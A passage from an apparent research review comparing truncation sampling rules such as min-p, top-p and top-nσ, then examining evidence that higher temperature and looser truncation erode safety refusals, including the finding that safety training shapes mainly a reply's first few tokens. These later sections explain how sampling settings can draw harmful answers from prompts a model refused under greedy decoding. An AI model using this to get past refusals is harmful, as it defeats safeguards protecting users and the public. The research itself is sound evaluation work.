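Bonferroni is a strict correction, and five results out of twelve is more than chance would normally produce. The ratings are consistent with a small average advantage for min-p, but they do not support the paper's original claim that it scored higher in every setting. The study also had every participant read the same three stories for each setting, a weakness that no reanalysis can fix. More participants would make the ratings of those stories more precise but reveal little about other stories the same setting might produce.

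The restored scores are also odd. Participants gave the untruncated stories at *T* = 3 an average of at least 6.8 for quality, although untruncated text at that temperature is normally incoherent. Nguyen and colleagues later found that their software, Hugging Face Transformers, had applied temperature after truncation, and they attribute the small differences between rules to this. (Roush and colleagues say the library applies temperature first by default.) But the order cannot matter when there is no truncation, so it cannot alone explain the high scores for untruncated stories. The software may have been applying some truncation by default, in which case the ratings are poor evidence about truly untruncated sampling.

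Schaeffer and colleagues asked whether min-p's benchmark scores had benefited from more tuning than the other rules received. They ran GSM8K on small models from four families at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p. They randomly drew equal numbers of configurations for each rule, recorded the best score in each draw, and averaged over 150 draws. Min-p did no better than the other rules. Nguyen and colleagues replied that the prompts were in the wrong format for most of the models. A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, with min-p ahead on 2 of 12 models.

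This is good evidence that min-p does not raise the best score a user can reach, but weak evidence about its effect at high temperature. The best score usually comes from a low temperature, where all the rules behave alike, so a rule could prevent a collapse at *T* = 2 without improving its best score.

The latest version of the min-p paper answers some of the criticisms. It restores the missing ratings, withdraws a claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p, and acknowledges Schaeffer and Kazdan's comments. It defends comparing rules at fixed temperatures, arguing that users usually pick a temperature and keep it. It also tests 20 configurations of each rule on GSM8K and finds that min-p offers a better trade-off between accuracy and the variety of correct solutions.

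The new version also adds a second human study, with different software, a longer story and a new scoring guide. Nguyen and colleagues say this study reinforces their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p led only in conditions where all the rules scored worse than they did elsewhere, so a reader who wanted the best story would have chosen a lower temperature. They accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperature. The two groups still disagree, mainly about whether that matters to anyone who can lower the temperature.

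### Accuracy at ordinary temperatures

Model makers and software packages mostly set default temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, while the large gains for min-p and top-nσ came at temperatures of 1.5 to 3. La Rosa, who devised none of the rules tested, compared them at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 on thirteen open models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K and from MMLU-Pro, a harder set of ten-option questions on academic and professional subjects.

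Ten of the models ran under eight decoding configurations: greedy decoding, sampling without truncation, four truncation rules applied after temperature, and two of those rules, top-p and min-p, applied before temperature.

Without truncation, six of the thirteen models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro between 0.7 and 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B, from the first group, with Google's Gemma 3 12B, from the second, by their percentage of correct answers on MMLU-Pro:

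| Rule and setting | Llama, 0.7 | Llama, 1.0 | Llama, 1.3 | Gemma, 0.7 | Gemma, 1.0 | Gemma, 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 47.8 | 39.7 | 7.0 | 63.7 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 16.0 | 65.7 | 66.7 | 63.8 |
| Top-k, 40 | 51.2 | 43.3 | 26.8 | 64.3 | 62.8 | 63.7 |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 39.5 | 65.3 | 67.0 | 65.5 |
| Top-nσ, 1 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 48.8 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 65.8 |

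At 1.3, the six fragile models often failed to reach an answer. The share of their replies that hit the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share with a wrong answer stayed level or fell. A typical failed reply from Llama began sensibly, then turned into random words partway through and continued that way until the limit. The few replies that Llama finished properly were as accurate as greedy decoding on the same questions.

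Truncation prevented most of the accuracy loss. At a temperature of 1.3, every rule improved every fragile model that La Rosa tested with truncation, and the best rule for each model and task brought accuracy to within six points of its level at 0.7. Top-nσ did best for Llama on MMLU-Pro, but min-p beat it by 46.0% to 38.7% on Hermes 3, which other developers had trained from the same base model. Without truncation, Hermes 3 lost 19 points, compared with 38 for Llama, so how much accuracy a model loses at high temperature depends partly on its training.

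At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, truncation barely improved the accuracy of the six robust models that La Rosa tested with it. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, but the study used only 50 questions per task, so a true gain of up to 9 points is still possible. Truncation did help Llama 3.1 at a normal temperature. The model's accuracy had already fallen at 1.0, and min-p and top-nσ each recovered about 11 points.

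Robust models also collapse, but at higher temperatures. Without truncation, Gemma had lost 63 points on MMLU-Pro by *T* = 2. La Rosa's results therefore support both sides of the min-p dispute. The reported gains are real, but they come from repairing damage that a lower temperature would have avoided. The study did not test stories or other open-ended writing, which developers originally designed these rules for.

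### Long tasks at high temperature

Roush and colleagues tested 29 open models, with 1 to 122 billion parameters, on longer tasks such as programming, essays and stories. Three of the five authors, including Roush and Nguyen, also wrote the min-p paper. Top-nσ, which other researchers devised, usually did best, ahead of min-p.

The table gives the median number of tokens each rule kept per step, with temperature applied first, for ten models writing stories. It also gives results for a separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, working as a coding agent, a program that runs commands and edits files by itself. The agent had to fix 100 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, and a fix counted only if it passed the project's own tests.

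| Rule and setting | Steps with one candidate, *T* = 1 | Median kept, *T* = 1 | Median kept, *T* = 2 | Faults fixed, *T* = 1 | Faults fixed, *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, 50 | 0% | about 50 | about 50 | 37 | 0 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 46% | 2 | 89,581 | 36 | 0 |
| Top-H, 0.4 | 62% | 1 | 54 | 33 | 0 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 59% | 1 | 14 | 35 | 16 |
| P-less | 93% | 1 | 21 | 33 | 50 |
| Top-nσ, 1 | 52% | 1 | 1 | 36 | 51 |

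Top-H is a newer rule that adds tokens in order of probability until the entropy of the kept set reaches a chosen share of the whole distribution's entropy.

The column for one-candidate steps helps explain why the rules are so hard to tell apart at *T* = 1. Every rule except top-k keeps only one token at about half of all steps or more, and these rules usually keep the same one. Even top-k usually draws the most likely token when the model is nearly certain.

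Roush and colleagues repeated the test at *T* = 2 with 100 new faults and three sizes of Qwen3.5. Agents using top-nσ fixed 46, 62 and 53 faults across the three sizes, and agents using top-p fixed none. One stray character can make an agent's command fail. At *T* = 1.5, agents using top-p produced 6.6 malformed commands per attempt, compared with 0.08 for top-nσ.

Roush and colleagues asked nine models for texts of at least 2,000 words and counted how many were coherent throughout and did not end in a repeating loop. At *T* = 1, 90% to 93% of texts met both criteria under every truncation rule, compared with 78% without truncation. So truncation helps long writing at an ordinary temperature, but the choice of rule makes little difference. At *T* = 2 the rules differed widely, with 93% of texts meeting both criteria under top-nσ, 74% under p-less, 69% under min-p and 1% under top-p.

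At high temperatures, better tuning does not make top-p produce good text. In a test of 22 settings across the rules, every top-p setting scored below 1.5 out of 10 for quality by *T* = 1.6, while min-p at 0.3 stayed above 4 up to *T* = 2.5. Across all the rules, the number of tokens kept predicted quality well, and no setting that typically kept more than about 100 tokens remained usable. For high temperatures, this resolves Schaeffer and colleagues' objection about unequal tuning.

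The order in which truncation and temperature are applied matters as much as the choice of rule. As described earlier, truncating first restored the quality of long texts under min-p and p-less, as judged by another language model. Roush and colleagues obtained a similar result on tasks that a program can mark instead, such as turning a web page into a table. At *T* = 2, min-p scored 25% with truncation first and 15% with temperature first. At *T* = 1.5, top-p at 0.95 scored 25% with truncation first and 1% with temperature first. In La Rosa's data, truncating first also raised top-p's MMLU-Pro accuracy for Llama at *T* = 1.3 from 16.0% to 37.5%.

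The pattern does not hold for Gemma 4 31B, which fixed about half of the faults under every rule at *T* = 1.5. At that temperature, top-p still kept a median of one token for Gemma, but tens of thousands for some other models. Roush and colleagues suspect that a built-in limit on Gemma's logits keeps its probabilities concentrated, but they did not test this.

A rule's test results can also depend on who runs the tests. *Top-H Decoding*, the paper that introduced top-H, claims gains over min-p of up to 25.63% on creative writing, and coherent text at higher temperatures. When Roush and colleagues tested top-H, it matched the other rules at *T* = 1 and collapsed at *T* = 2. Three of them are co-authors of min-p and so have a stake in that comparison, although the coding results depend little on judgement.

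These results don't show that *T* = 2 is worth using. Top-nσ protects quality by keeping so few tokens that temperature has little effect. People usually raise temperature to get more varied text, but the human ratings of min-p stories show little increase in variety. Diversity scored 7.7 at *T* = 1, 8.0 at *T* = 2 and 7.7 at *T* = 3, and these differences are within the margin of error. Some agents did perform better at *T* = 2. On the original faults, Qwen3.5-9B with top-nσ fixed 51 at *T* = 2 and 36 at *T* = 1, partly because fewer attempts ran out of steps. On the new faults, it fixed 46 at both temperatures.

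### The words that truncation removes

The studies discussed so far treat the tail mainly as a source of errors. Garcés Arias and colleagues object instead that truncation removes words people would choose. Their main evidence is the test described earlier, which counted how often each rule would have excluded a human writer's next token. They had no stake in the rules they compared, although three of them helped devise another rule, Min-k, which they did not include.

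The model ranked the median human token first or second, but the average rank was between 50 and 155 because a minority ranked much lower. Top-k excluded 18.8% of human tokens at *k* = 10 and 8.1% at *k* = 50. Top-p excluded 8.8% at 0.9 and 4.7% at 0.95. Epsilon sampling, which uses a fixed probability floor, excluded 4.2% at its loosest setting, even though it kept less than half as many tokens on average as top-p at 0.95.

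The excluded tokens often belonged to words that carry meaning. In a separate test on three sizes of GPT-2, top-k with *k* = 10 excluded 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only 12% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". With *k* = 50, it excluded 24% and 3%, respectively.

The share of human tokens that a rule excluded was also close to the share of probability it removed. Top-p at 0.9 removed about 8% of the probability on average and 8.8% of the human tokens. People therefore chose tokens from the removed tail about as often as the models predicted, so the tail is probably not just noise. Sampling from it could still produce bad writing, because a writer picks a rare word that fits, while a random draw may land on any of thousands of others.

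Garcés Arias and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could usually tell machine text from human text by its predictability and variety of phrases. But the classifier's results had almost no relationship to 300 human ratings of quality. Recognisably artificial text is not necessarily bad, and unpredictable text can be nonsense.

### What a stricter rule would cost

At temperatures up to about 1, switching between top-p, min-p and top-nσ usually makes little measurable difference to accuracy or judged quality. When there is a difference, it can favour the stricter rule, as it did for Llama 3.1. Roush and colleagues tested models on questions about very long documents, and at *T* = 1 top-nσ scored 39.5% and top-p scored 36.6%.

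The strictest rules, however, can reduce accuracy substantially. Roush and colleagues also gave six models competition mathematics problems that need long reasoning. At *T* = 0.6, top-p at 0.95 solved 42.4%, min-p 41.7% and top-nσ 41.2%, but top-H solved only 33.2% and p-less 31.2%. On a second set of problems, with four models, top-p solved 57.2% and p-less 43.6%. P-less is close to greedy decoding, which did worst on both sets because at least half of its attempts ended in a loop. A developer who wanted a smaller candidate set for safety would therefore probably lose little accuracy with min-p or top-nσ, but could lose 11 to 14 percentage points on problems like these with p-less.

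Strict truncation rules probably make writing more repetitive and narrow its choice of words. Roush and colleagues had models write stories of up to 16,000 tokens at *T* = 1, prompting them to continue whenever they stopped. Under top-p, 50% of the texts ended in a loop, compared with 89% under p-less, the strictest rule. Strictness does not fully explain the difference, since the rate under top-nσ was 39%. No study has measured how many human word choices min-p, p-less or top-nσ would exclude, but a rule that nearly always keeps a single token must exclude many of them.

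At temperatures above about 1.3, the choice of truncation rule can determine whether a model produces usable text. The rules that preserve quality at these temperatures keep the candidate set small, so a developer who needs a high temperature has a reason to prefer a strict rule, apart from any effect on safety.

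## The case that sampling settings weaken refusals

Developers often test a model's refusals at one decoding setting, while users may run it at another. One reason for concern is that a test with greedy decoding shows which reply ranks first, but not how far ahead it is.

Two models can both refuse a harmful request under greedy decoding, and so get the same score on a greedy test, even if one gives refusals 97% of the probability, as in the earlier example, and the other gives them 99.99%. If a single token decided between refusing and answering, setting *T* = 2 would replace the odds with their square root. The first model's odds of refusing would fall from about 32:1 to 5.7:1, so it would answer 15% of the time, while the second would answer 1% of the time. Real replies rarely depend on one token, so these figures only illustrate how a greedy test can miss such a difference.

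Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, point out that people who deploy models routinely compress them and raise the temperature to cut cost, delay or repetition, while safety evaluations usually treat both choices as fixed technical details. Quantization, the kind of compression they study, stores a model's weights with less precision, which shifts its logits slightly. They test combinations of the two changes in a factorial design, which can detect cases where a model still refuses under either change alone but not under both together.

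Sampling could make refusals less predictable, so that the same prompt is refused on one run and answered on the next. It could also lower the overall refusal rate. At ordinary temperatures, the evidence for unpredictability is much stronger than the evidence for a lower rate.

### Early results

Research on decoding and harmful text began before chatbots that refuse requests became common. Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, studied GPT-2 and GPT-Neo 1.3B, which have no refusal training and continue whatever text they are given. The researchers wrote openings that mentioned a group defined by gender, race, religion or sexual orientation, such as "The man worked as", and generated 100 continuations of each at every decoding setting. Software scored each continuation for negative sentiment and for negative regard, meaning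 a low social opinion of the group.

More varied text was also more negative, with correlations above 0.83 for every rule and measure. As top-p increased, the share of GPT-Neo's continuations with negative regard rose from 14.2% to 34.9% for Christians and from 37.6% to 45.5% for atheists.

Dhamala and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that negativity was unrelated to human ratings of quality. For temperature, three of the four correlations were around −0.85, so more negative text also tended to get lower ratings. The study supports the case only indirectly, because it used GPT-2, which doesn't refuse requests. It shows that decoding settings can change what a text expresses about people as well as how well it reads.

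In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that decoding settings strongly affected whether open models with safety training complied with harmful requests. Howard and colleagues cite this result as a reason for their own work.

In *S-Eval*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed temperature, top-p and top-k one at a time in two families of safety-trained models, Qwen and Llama 2. They trained a model to label each reply as safe or harmful, and it had a balanced accuracy of 88% against human labels in a separate check on 1,000 English replies. The share of safe replies fell gradually as temperature or top-p rose. As *k* rose, the share fell at first and then levelled off.

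Yuan and colleagues used only prompts that a model had answered safely under greedy decoding, so every score started at 100% and random variation could only lower it. They left out prompts that drew harmful greedy replies, some of which the model might have refused under sampling. The results therefore show that a safe greedy reply does not guarantee safe sampled ones, but not that the models became less safe overall.

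### Refusals lost as temperature rises

Howard and colleagues ran a much larger test in their work on refusal-gated decoding, a method meant to preserve refusals at high temperature. They gave seven open models 2,650 prompts: 200 from JailbreakBench, 450 from XSTest and 2,000 from WildJailbreak. All three collections mix harmful and harmless requests, and by their labels a model should refuse 1,300 of the prompts and answer 1,350.

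Each model first replied to every prompt under greedy decoding, and the panel of three judging models identified the refusals. The researchers then sampled ten replies per prompt at each of three temperatures, about 556,000 in all. They counted how often each model still coherently refused the prompts it had refused before, and did not count degenerate replies as refusals.

On average, direct sampling kept 91.9% of greedy refusals at *T* = 2. Averaging the published results for the lower temperatures in the same way gives 96.8% at *T* = 1 and 95.1% at *T* = 1.5. About two-fifths of the loss at *T* = 2 had already occurred at *T* = 1, the default in many programs.

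The table shows two measures for each model. The "kept" columns cover only WildJailbreak, the largest collection, and give the percentage of greedily refused prompts that the model also refused in a single draw. The "any of ten" columns cover all three collections and give the percentage of greedily refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal among ten draws.

| Model | Kept, *T* = 1 | Kept, *T* = 1.5 | Kept, *T* = 2 | Any of ten, *T* = 1 | Any of ten, *T* = 1.5 | Any of ten, *T* = 2 |
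|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.2 | 92.2 | 90.7 | 17.2 | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5 | 94.9 | 93.0 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94.5 | 92.8 | 84.0 | 14.2 | 18.6 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 96.7 | 94.9 | 93.2 | 10.5 | 15.8 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 94.0 | 90.6 | 86.3 | 16.9 | 25.8 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 97.3 | 96.3 | 94.9 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.5 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 15.6 |

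Every model refused less often with each increase in temperature. The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, refused least often at *T* = 2, so larger models were not reliably more resistant. Degenerate text replaced some of Qwen's refusals and made up as much as 7% of its WildJailbreak replies at that temperature. Gemma 4 E4B did worst in the "any of ten" columns, which exclude degenerate text.

Most of Qwen2.5's refusals were very stable at *T* = 2, while a minority failed repeatedly. If every refusal had been equally likely to fail, more than half of the refused prompts would have produced a non-refusal within ten draws, but only 25.1% did.

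These figures overstate the loss of safety for two reasons. First, about 11% of the greedy refusals were replies to requests that the collections labeled harmless, where losing the refusal is an improvement. Second, like the *S-Eval* test, the measure starts from refusals, so it misses any harmful prompt that a model answered under greedy decoding but refused under sampling.

Howard and colleagues also scored the replies against the collections' labels, which avoids both problems. In their pooled results for the 1,300 harmful prompts, the average refusal rate fell from 83.2% under greedy decoding to 79.7% at *T* = 2, a net drop of 3.5 points. That is less than half the drop the 91.9% figure suggests, even though this scoring still counts degenerate replies as failures to refuse. The drop ranged from about 1 point for Gemma 4 12B to 8.7 points for Qwen3.8-27B. On the harmful XSTest prompts,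 Gemma 4 E2B refused slightly more often at *T* = 2 (85.1%) than under greedy decoding (83.5%).

The small net drop does not invalidate the "any of ten" result, because a new refusal on one prompt does not protect anyone from a harmful answer to another. For a company that serves millions of requests, the prompts that sometimes get harmful answers matter even if the average barely changes.

Non-refusals are not always harmful, and in the same experiment high temperature rarely turned a harmless answer into a harmful one. Where the greedy reply was a harmless non-refusal, between 0.72% and 1.40% of the replies at *T* = 2 were harmful, depending on the model. These rates exclude prompts that the model had refused, so they do not show how many of the lost refusals became harmful replies.

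### Unstable decisions at ordinary temperatures

Few people run a chatbot at *T* = 2. Larsen tested temperatures from 0 to 1.0, which cover most normal use. The average of 24.9% of prompts with changing labels, given earlier, combines the effects of temperature and chance, so he also held the temperature fixed and compared only the five random seeds. This table gives the percentage of prompts whose label changed between seeds:

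| Model | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.3 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| Average | 7.8 | 13.9 | 16.8 | 19.4 |

More than half of the average increase came between 0 and 0.3, a setting many users would consider cautious. Between 0.3 and 1.0, Qwen3 8B's rate hardly changed, while Llama's nearly doubled.

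The changes at *T* = 0 come partly from the rounding differences mentioned earlier. The result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. For example, in standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. When a graphics chip processes many prompts together, that order can vary from run to run, which is enough to change which of two almost tied tokens ranks higher.

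At *T* = 0, Llama 3.1 gave five identical replies to 73.4% of prompts, compared with 17.6% for Qwen2.5. The judge added variation of its own because it ran at its default temperature of 1.0. Even when all five replies were identical, it gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 Qwen2.5 prompts and 1 of 643 Llama 3.1 prompts. The averages of 7.8% at *T* = 0 and 19.4% at *T* = 1.0 therefore both include some labelling error, so the gap between them is a better guide to the effect of temperature than either figure alone.

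The instability also persists under a stricter check. Two judges labelled the replies of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and when Larsen kept only the replies on which both agreed, the share of prompts whose labels changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This filter may remove real variation along with errors, since judges are most likely to disagree about borderline replies.

Copyright requests were by far the least stable, but some other requests were unstable too. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. For Llama 3.1, 22% of the 118 prompts about hacking and 20% of the 30 prompts about misinformation were unstable. Prompts with blatant words such as "bomb" or "kill" tended to be more stable, though the relationship was weak.

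He also found that, within each model, prompts with more compliant replies had less stable labels, and he interprets this as models switching between refusing and complying on borderline requests. Some of that pattern is arithmetic, because when most prompts get only refusals, any prompt with a few compliant replies must have mixed labels.

Testing a model with one reply per prompt becomes less informative as temperature rises. In Llama 3.1, a single reply matched the majority label of the five replies generated at the same temperature in 98.7% of cases at *T* = 0, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the single reply was itself one of the five. Larsen recommends one reply per prompt under greedy decoding, three at low temperature and more at higher temperatures.

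None of this shows that models become more harmful on average as temperature rises from 0 to 1.0. Labels can also change from compliance to refusal, and full compliance was lowest at *T* = 1.0.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) has more direct evidence about average harmfulness. It compared *T* = 0 with *T* = 0.7, an ordinary temperature, on several versions of Llama and Mistral models, averaging over five random seeds. Every Llama-based version had a higher average harmfulness score at 0.7, but temperature made no discernible difference to the Mistral-based ones.

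### Separating temperature from truncation

Most of these results concern temperature. Truncation could have its own effect, because a more permissive rule admits tokens that a stricter one would remove. However, few experiments vary only the truncation rule.

In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Their method, PreSafe, trains a model to decide before starting those steps whether to refuse. To test the effect of sampling settings, they varied temperature, top-p and top-k for two PreSafe models, built from 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1, and measured how often each model gave a harmful reply to prompts from two collections.

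Harmful replies generally became more common with higher temperature, top-p or top-k. Temperature had the largest effect, especially on WildJailbreak, where the rate of harmful replies rose sharply at temperatures above 0.8. Top-p and top-k had milder effects, though safety still declined at very high values.

Unlike *S-Eval*, Chen and colleagues' test included prompts that the models had not already refused, so the rise in harmful replies is a net change. However, the rise comes from only two models with the same unusual safety training, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, tended to overcount harmful replies. Of the replies it flagged, 23% were safe according to the majority of four judging models. The direction of the trend is therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

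The studies differ in which settings they changed and how they handled truncation:

| Study | Settings changed | Truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Dhamala and colleagues | Temperature, top-p and top-k, separately | Varied, on models without refusal training |
| Yuan and colleagues | Temperature, top-p and top-k, separately | Varied, with the other settings at their defaults |
| Chen and colleagues | Temperature, top-p and top-k | Varied, on two PreSafe models |
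| Larsen | Temperature and random seed | None |
| Howard and colleagues | Temperature and random seed | One fixed scheme for each model |

In the *S-Eval* test, the default top-p rule stayed on while *k* changed. Yuan and colleagues suggest that safety levelled off partly because top-p was already removing most of the extra tokens once *k* was large. They also suggest that tokens far down the ranking have too little probability to matter much. Their result may therefore be weak evidence about top-k used alone.

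The effect that Howard and colleagues attribute to temperature probably comes partly from truncation. They kept each model's truncation settings fixed, but vLLM, the program they used, applies temperature before truncation, so a top-p rule admits more tokens as temperature rises. Six of the seven models combined top-p with a top-k limit of 20 or 64, which capped the number of candidate tokens. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to fix the candidate sets at *T* = 1 and then raise the temperature.

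The differences in truncation also make it hard to compare models. Llama 3.1 had the fewest non-refusals at *T* = 1, but it was the only model that used p-less sampling. That rule usually keeps a single token at *T* = 1, so the replies were probably close to greedy ones. Llama's "any of ten" rate rose almost fivefold by *T* = 2, more steeply than any other model's.

Howard and colleagues switched Llama to p-less because its default top-p rule produced almost entirely garbled text at *T* = 2. With p-less, the output remained readable, and 15.6% of the prompts the model had refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten draws. Truncation rules that keep text coherent at high temperatures can therefore expose weaknesses in refusals that garbled text would have hidden.

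## The case that training matters more than sampling settings

A sampler can draw only tokens that the model gives some probability. If a model sometimes gives a harmful answer at *T* = 1, its training left that answer likely enough to be drawn, even if greedy decoding never produces it. On this view, ordinary changes in temperature or truncation barely affect how often a model refuses, and when the effect is large, the training is at fault. The view draws on two studies that found some sampling settings had little or no effect, and on a theory of what safety training changes in a model.

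### Two studies with small or missing effects

Xie and colleagues sampled most of the replies for SORRY-Bench at *T* = 0.7 without truncation. To check whether that choice mattered, they ran six open models again with greedy decoding. These are the percentages of the 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled:

| Model | Greedy | *T* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 23 | 22 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36 | 35 |
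| Gemma 7B | 21 | 18 |
| Vicuna 7B | 37 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 65 | 67 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 65 | 68 |

Four of the six models were slightly less safe under greedy decoding, the opposite of what we would expect if sampling made models less safe. The largest gap, for Vicuna, is only 22 requests, and another table in the same paper lists Vicuna at 35% instead of 32%. Xie and colleagues also ran 26 open models three times each at temperature 0.7 and found that the rates barely changed between runs.

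Differences between models were far larger. With mostly the same settings, the share of requests that the benchmark's 56 models fulfilled ranged from under 10% for Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 to over 90% for an early Mistral model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fulfilled 27% in its June 2023 version, 11% in November and 16% the following January. Companies also disagree about what a model should refuse, so not all of this variation comes from better or worse training. Xie and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's fairly high 30% partly to OpenAI's decision to permit more.

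The second study, *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models, including 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both DeepSeek models became less safe as temperature rose to 1.2. For the 7B model, the share of prompts that got five safe replies out of five fell from 30% to under 20%. Changing the top-p or top-k value made no significant difference to either model's safety.

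That measure depends on how much the replies vary as well as on how harmful they are. At *T* = 0 the five replies are nearly identical, so a model that replies safely to 60% of prompts scores about 60%. If the model instead had a 60% chance of replying safely on each draw for every prompt, the average reply would be just as safe, but the score would be 0.6⁵, or 8%. Jiang and colleagues also plot the average share of safe replies and describe safety as falling overall, but the 30% figure overstates how much less safe a typical reply became.

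Training had a much larger effect on the same 7B model. Chen and colleagues found that the model failed to refuse 66.0% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a set of about 300 prompts that break usage policies, and 5.4% after their PreSafe training.

### How much of the disagreement is real

The studies that found effects mostly asked a different question or used higher temperatures:

| Study | Temperatures | Models | Measure | Result as temperature rose |
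|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 0 and 0.7 | Six chat models | Unsafe requests fulfilled | Between 5 points lower and 3 points higher |
| Jiang and colleagues | Up to 1.2 | Two reasoning models | Prompts with five safe replies | 30% to under 20% for one model |
| Larsen | 0 to 1.0 | Four chat models | Prompts whose label changed between seeds | 7.8% to 19.4% |
| Howard and colleagues | 0 to 2 | Seven open models | Harmful prompts refused | 83.2% to 79.7% |

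The two sets of results are compatible, and the range of temperatures tested explains much of the difference between them. Howard and colleagues found a net drop of only 3.5 points at *T* = 2, so the drop at *T* = 0.7 is probably too small for a test with 440 prompts to detect.

Differences in scoring explain most of the remaining difference between the studies' results. Larsen counted label changes in either direction, while the *S-Eval* test could record only losses of safety. Xie and colleagues measured the average, so they would have missed changes that cancelled out. They acknowledge that a fuller test would cover a range of decoding settings and say they lacked the resources to run one.

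The type of model matters too. Chen and colleagues' PreSafe models, which also became less safe at higher temperatures, come from the same two DeepSeek models that Jiang and colleagues tested. Both groups found that temperature mattered more than top-p or top-k, and they disagree only about whether those two settings have a mild or negligible effect.

Huang and colleagues reported the one remaining large effect in 2023. Supporters of the training view accept this result but attribute it to how developers trained the models in that study.

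### Why a refusal may depend on its first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training teaches a model to open with a refusal but changes little about what the model would write after any other opening. They call this shallow safety alignment.

To measure it, they collected 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer. They gave a model the request and the first part of the answer, and looked at its probabilities for the next token. They did this for a safety-trained model and for its base model, the version before any such training, and compared the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

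*D*ₖ = Σᵥ *a*ᵥ ln(*a*ᵥ / *b*ᵥ)

Here *a*ᵥ and *b*ᵥ are the probabilities that the trained and base models give to token *v* at position *k* of the answer, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. Averaging it over all 330 pairs gives one number for each position.

As a simplified example, treat all tokens that lead to a refusal as one token and all others as a second. Suppose that at the first position the trained model gives the refusal token 98% and the base model gives it 10%. The divergence is 0.98 ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.90) = 2.16. If, thirty tokens into the harmful answer, the trained model gives it 12% and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is only 0.002, so safety training has had almost no effect at that point.

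In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Both models' refusals were also very uniform. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues made the base models begin every reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The models had already learned in pretraining to continue such an apology with text that usually doesn't help.

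Shallow training would explain why sampling can matter. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of starting one multiplied by the probability of continuing it, and shallow training lowers only the probability of starting. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer 1% of the time and then continues it 90% of the time, for a total of 0.9%. If a looser sampler raises the starting rate to 5%, the total rises to 4.5%. If training had also cut the continuation rate to 5%, the same change of sampler would raise the total from 0.05% to 0.25%.

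The sampler multiplies the risk by five in both cases, so deeper training lowers the risk, but the sampler still affects it. The example may also overstate the benefit of training, because a high temperature acts on every token and could make a later return to a refusal less likely too. How much a truncation rule changes the first factor depends on whether it keeps the tokens that start an answer.

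### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest that a model never learns from the usual training data how to recover after beginning a harmful answer. People who write example replies do not begin such an answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, where the model is scored on its own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so it is not penalized for continuing one.

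Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue in the direction the text has already taken. Even a base model can predict much of a refusal from its first few words, so training has less to teach it about the rest.

For each token in the training text, the gradient of the loss −ln *p* with respect to that token's logit is *p* − 1, so training pushes the logit up in proportion to 1 − *p*. The push is 0.98 for the first word of a refusal if the base model gives it a probability of 0.02, but only 0.05 for a later word that already has a probability of 0.95. Lyu and colleagues prove a more general result. When the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is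 smaller than *C*√(2ε), where *C* limits how strongly the model's weights affect its logits. With small enough training steps, the later probabilities then stay close to the base model's throughout training. The proof covers ordinary training on example replies and direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of preference alignment.

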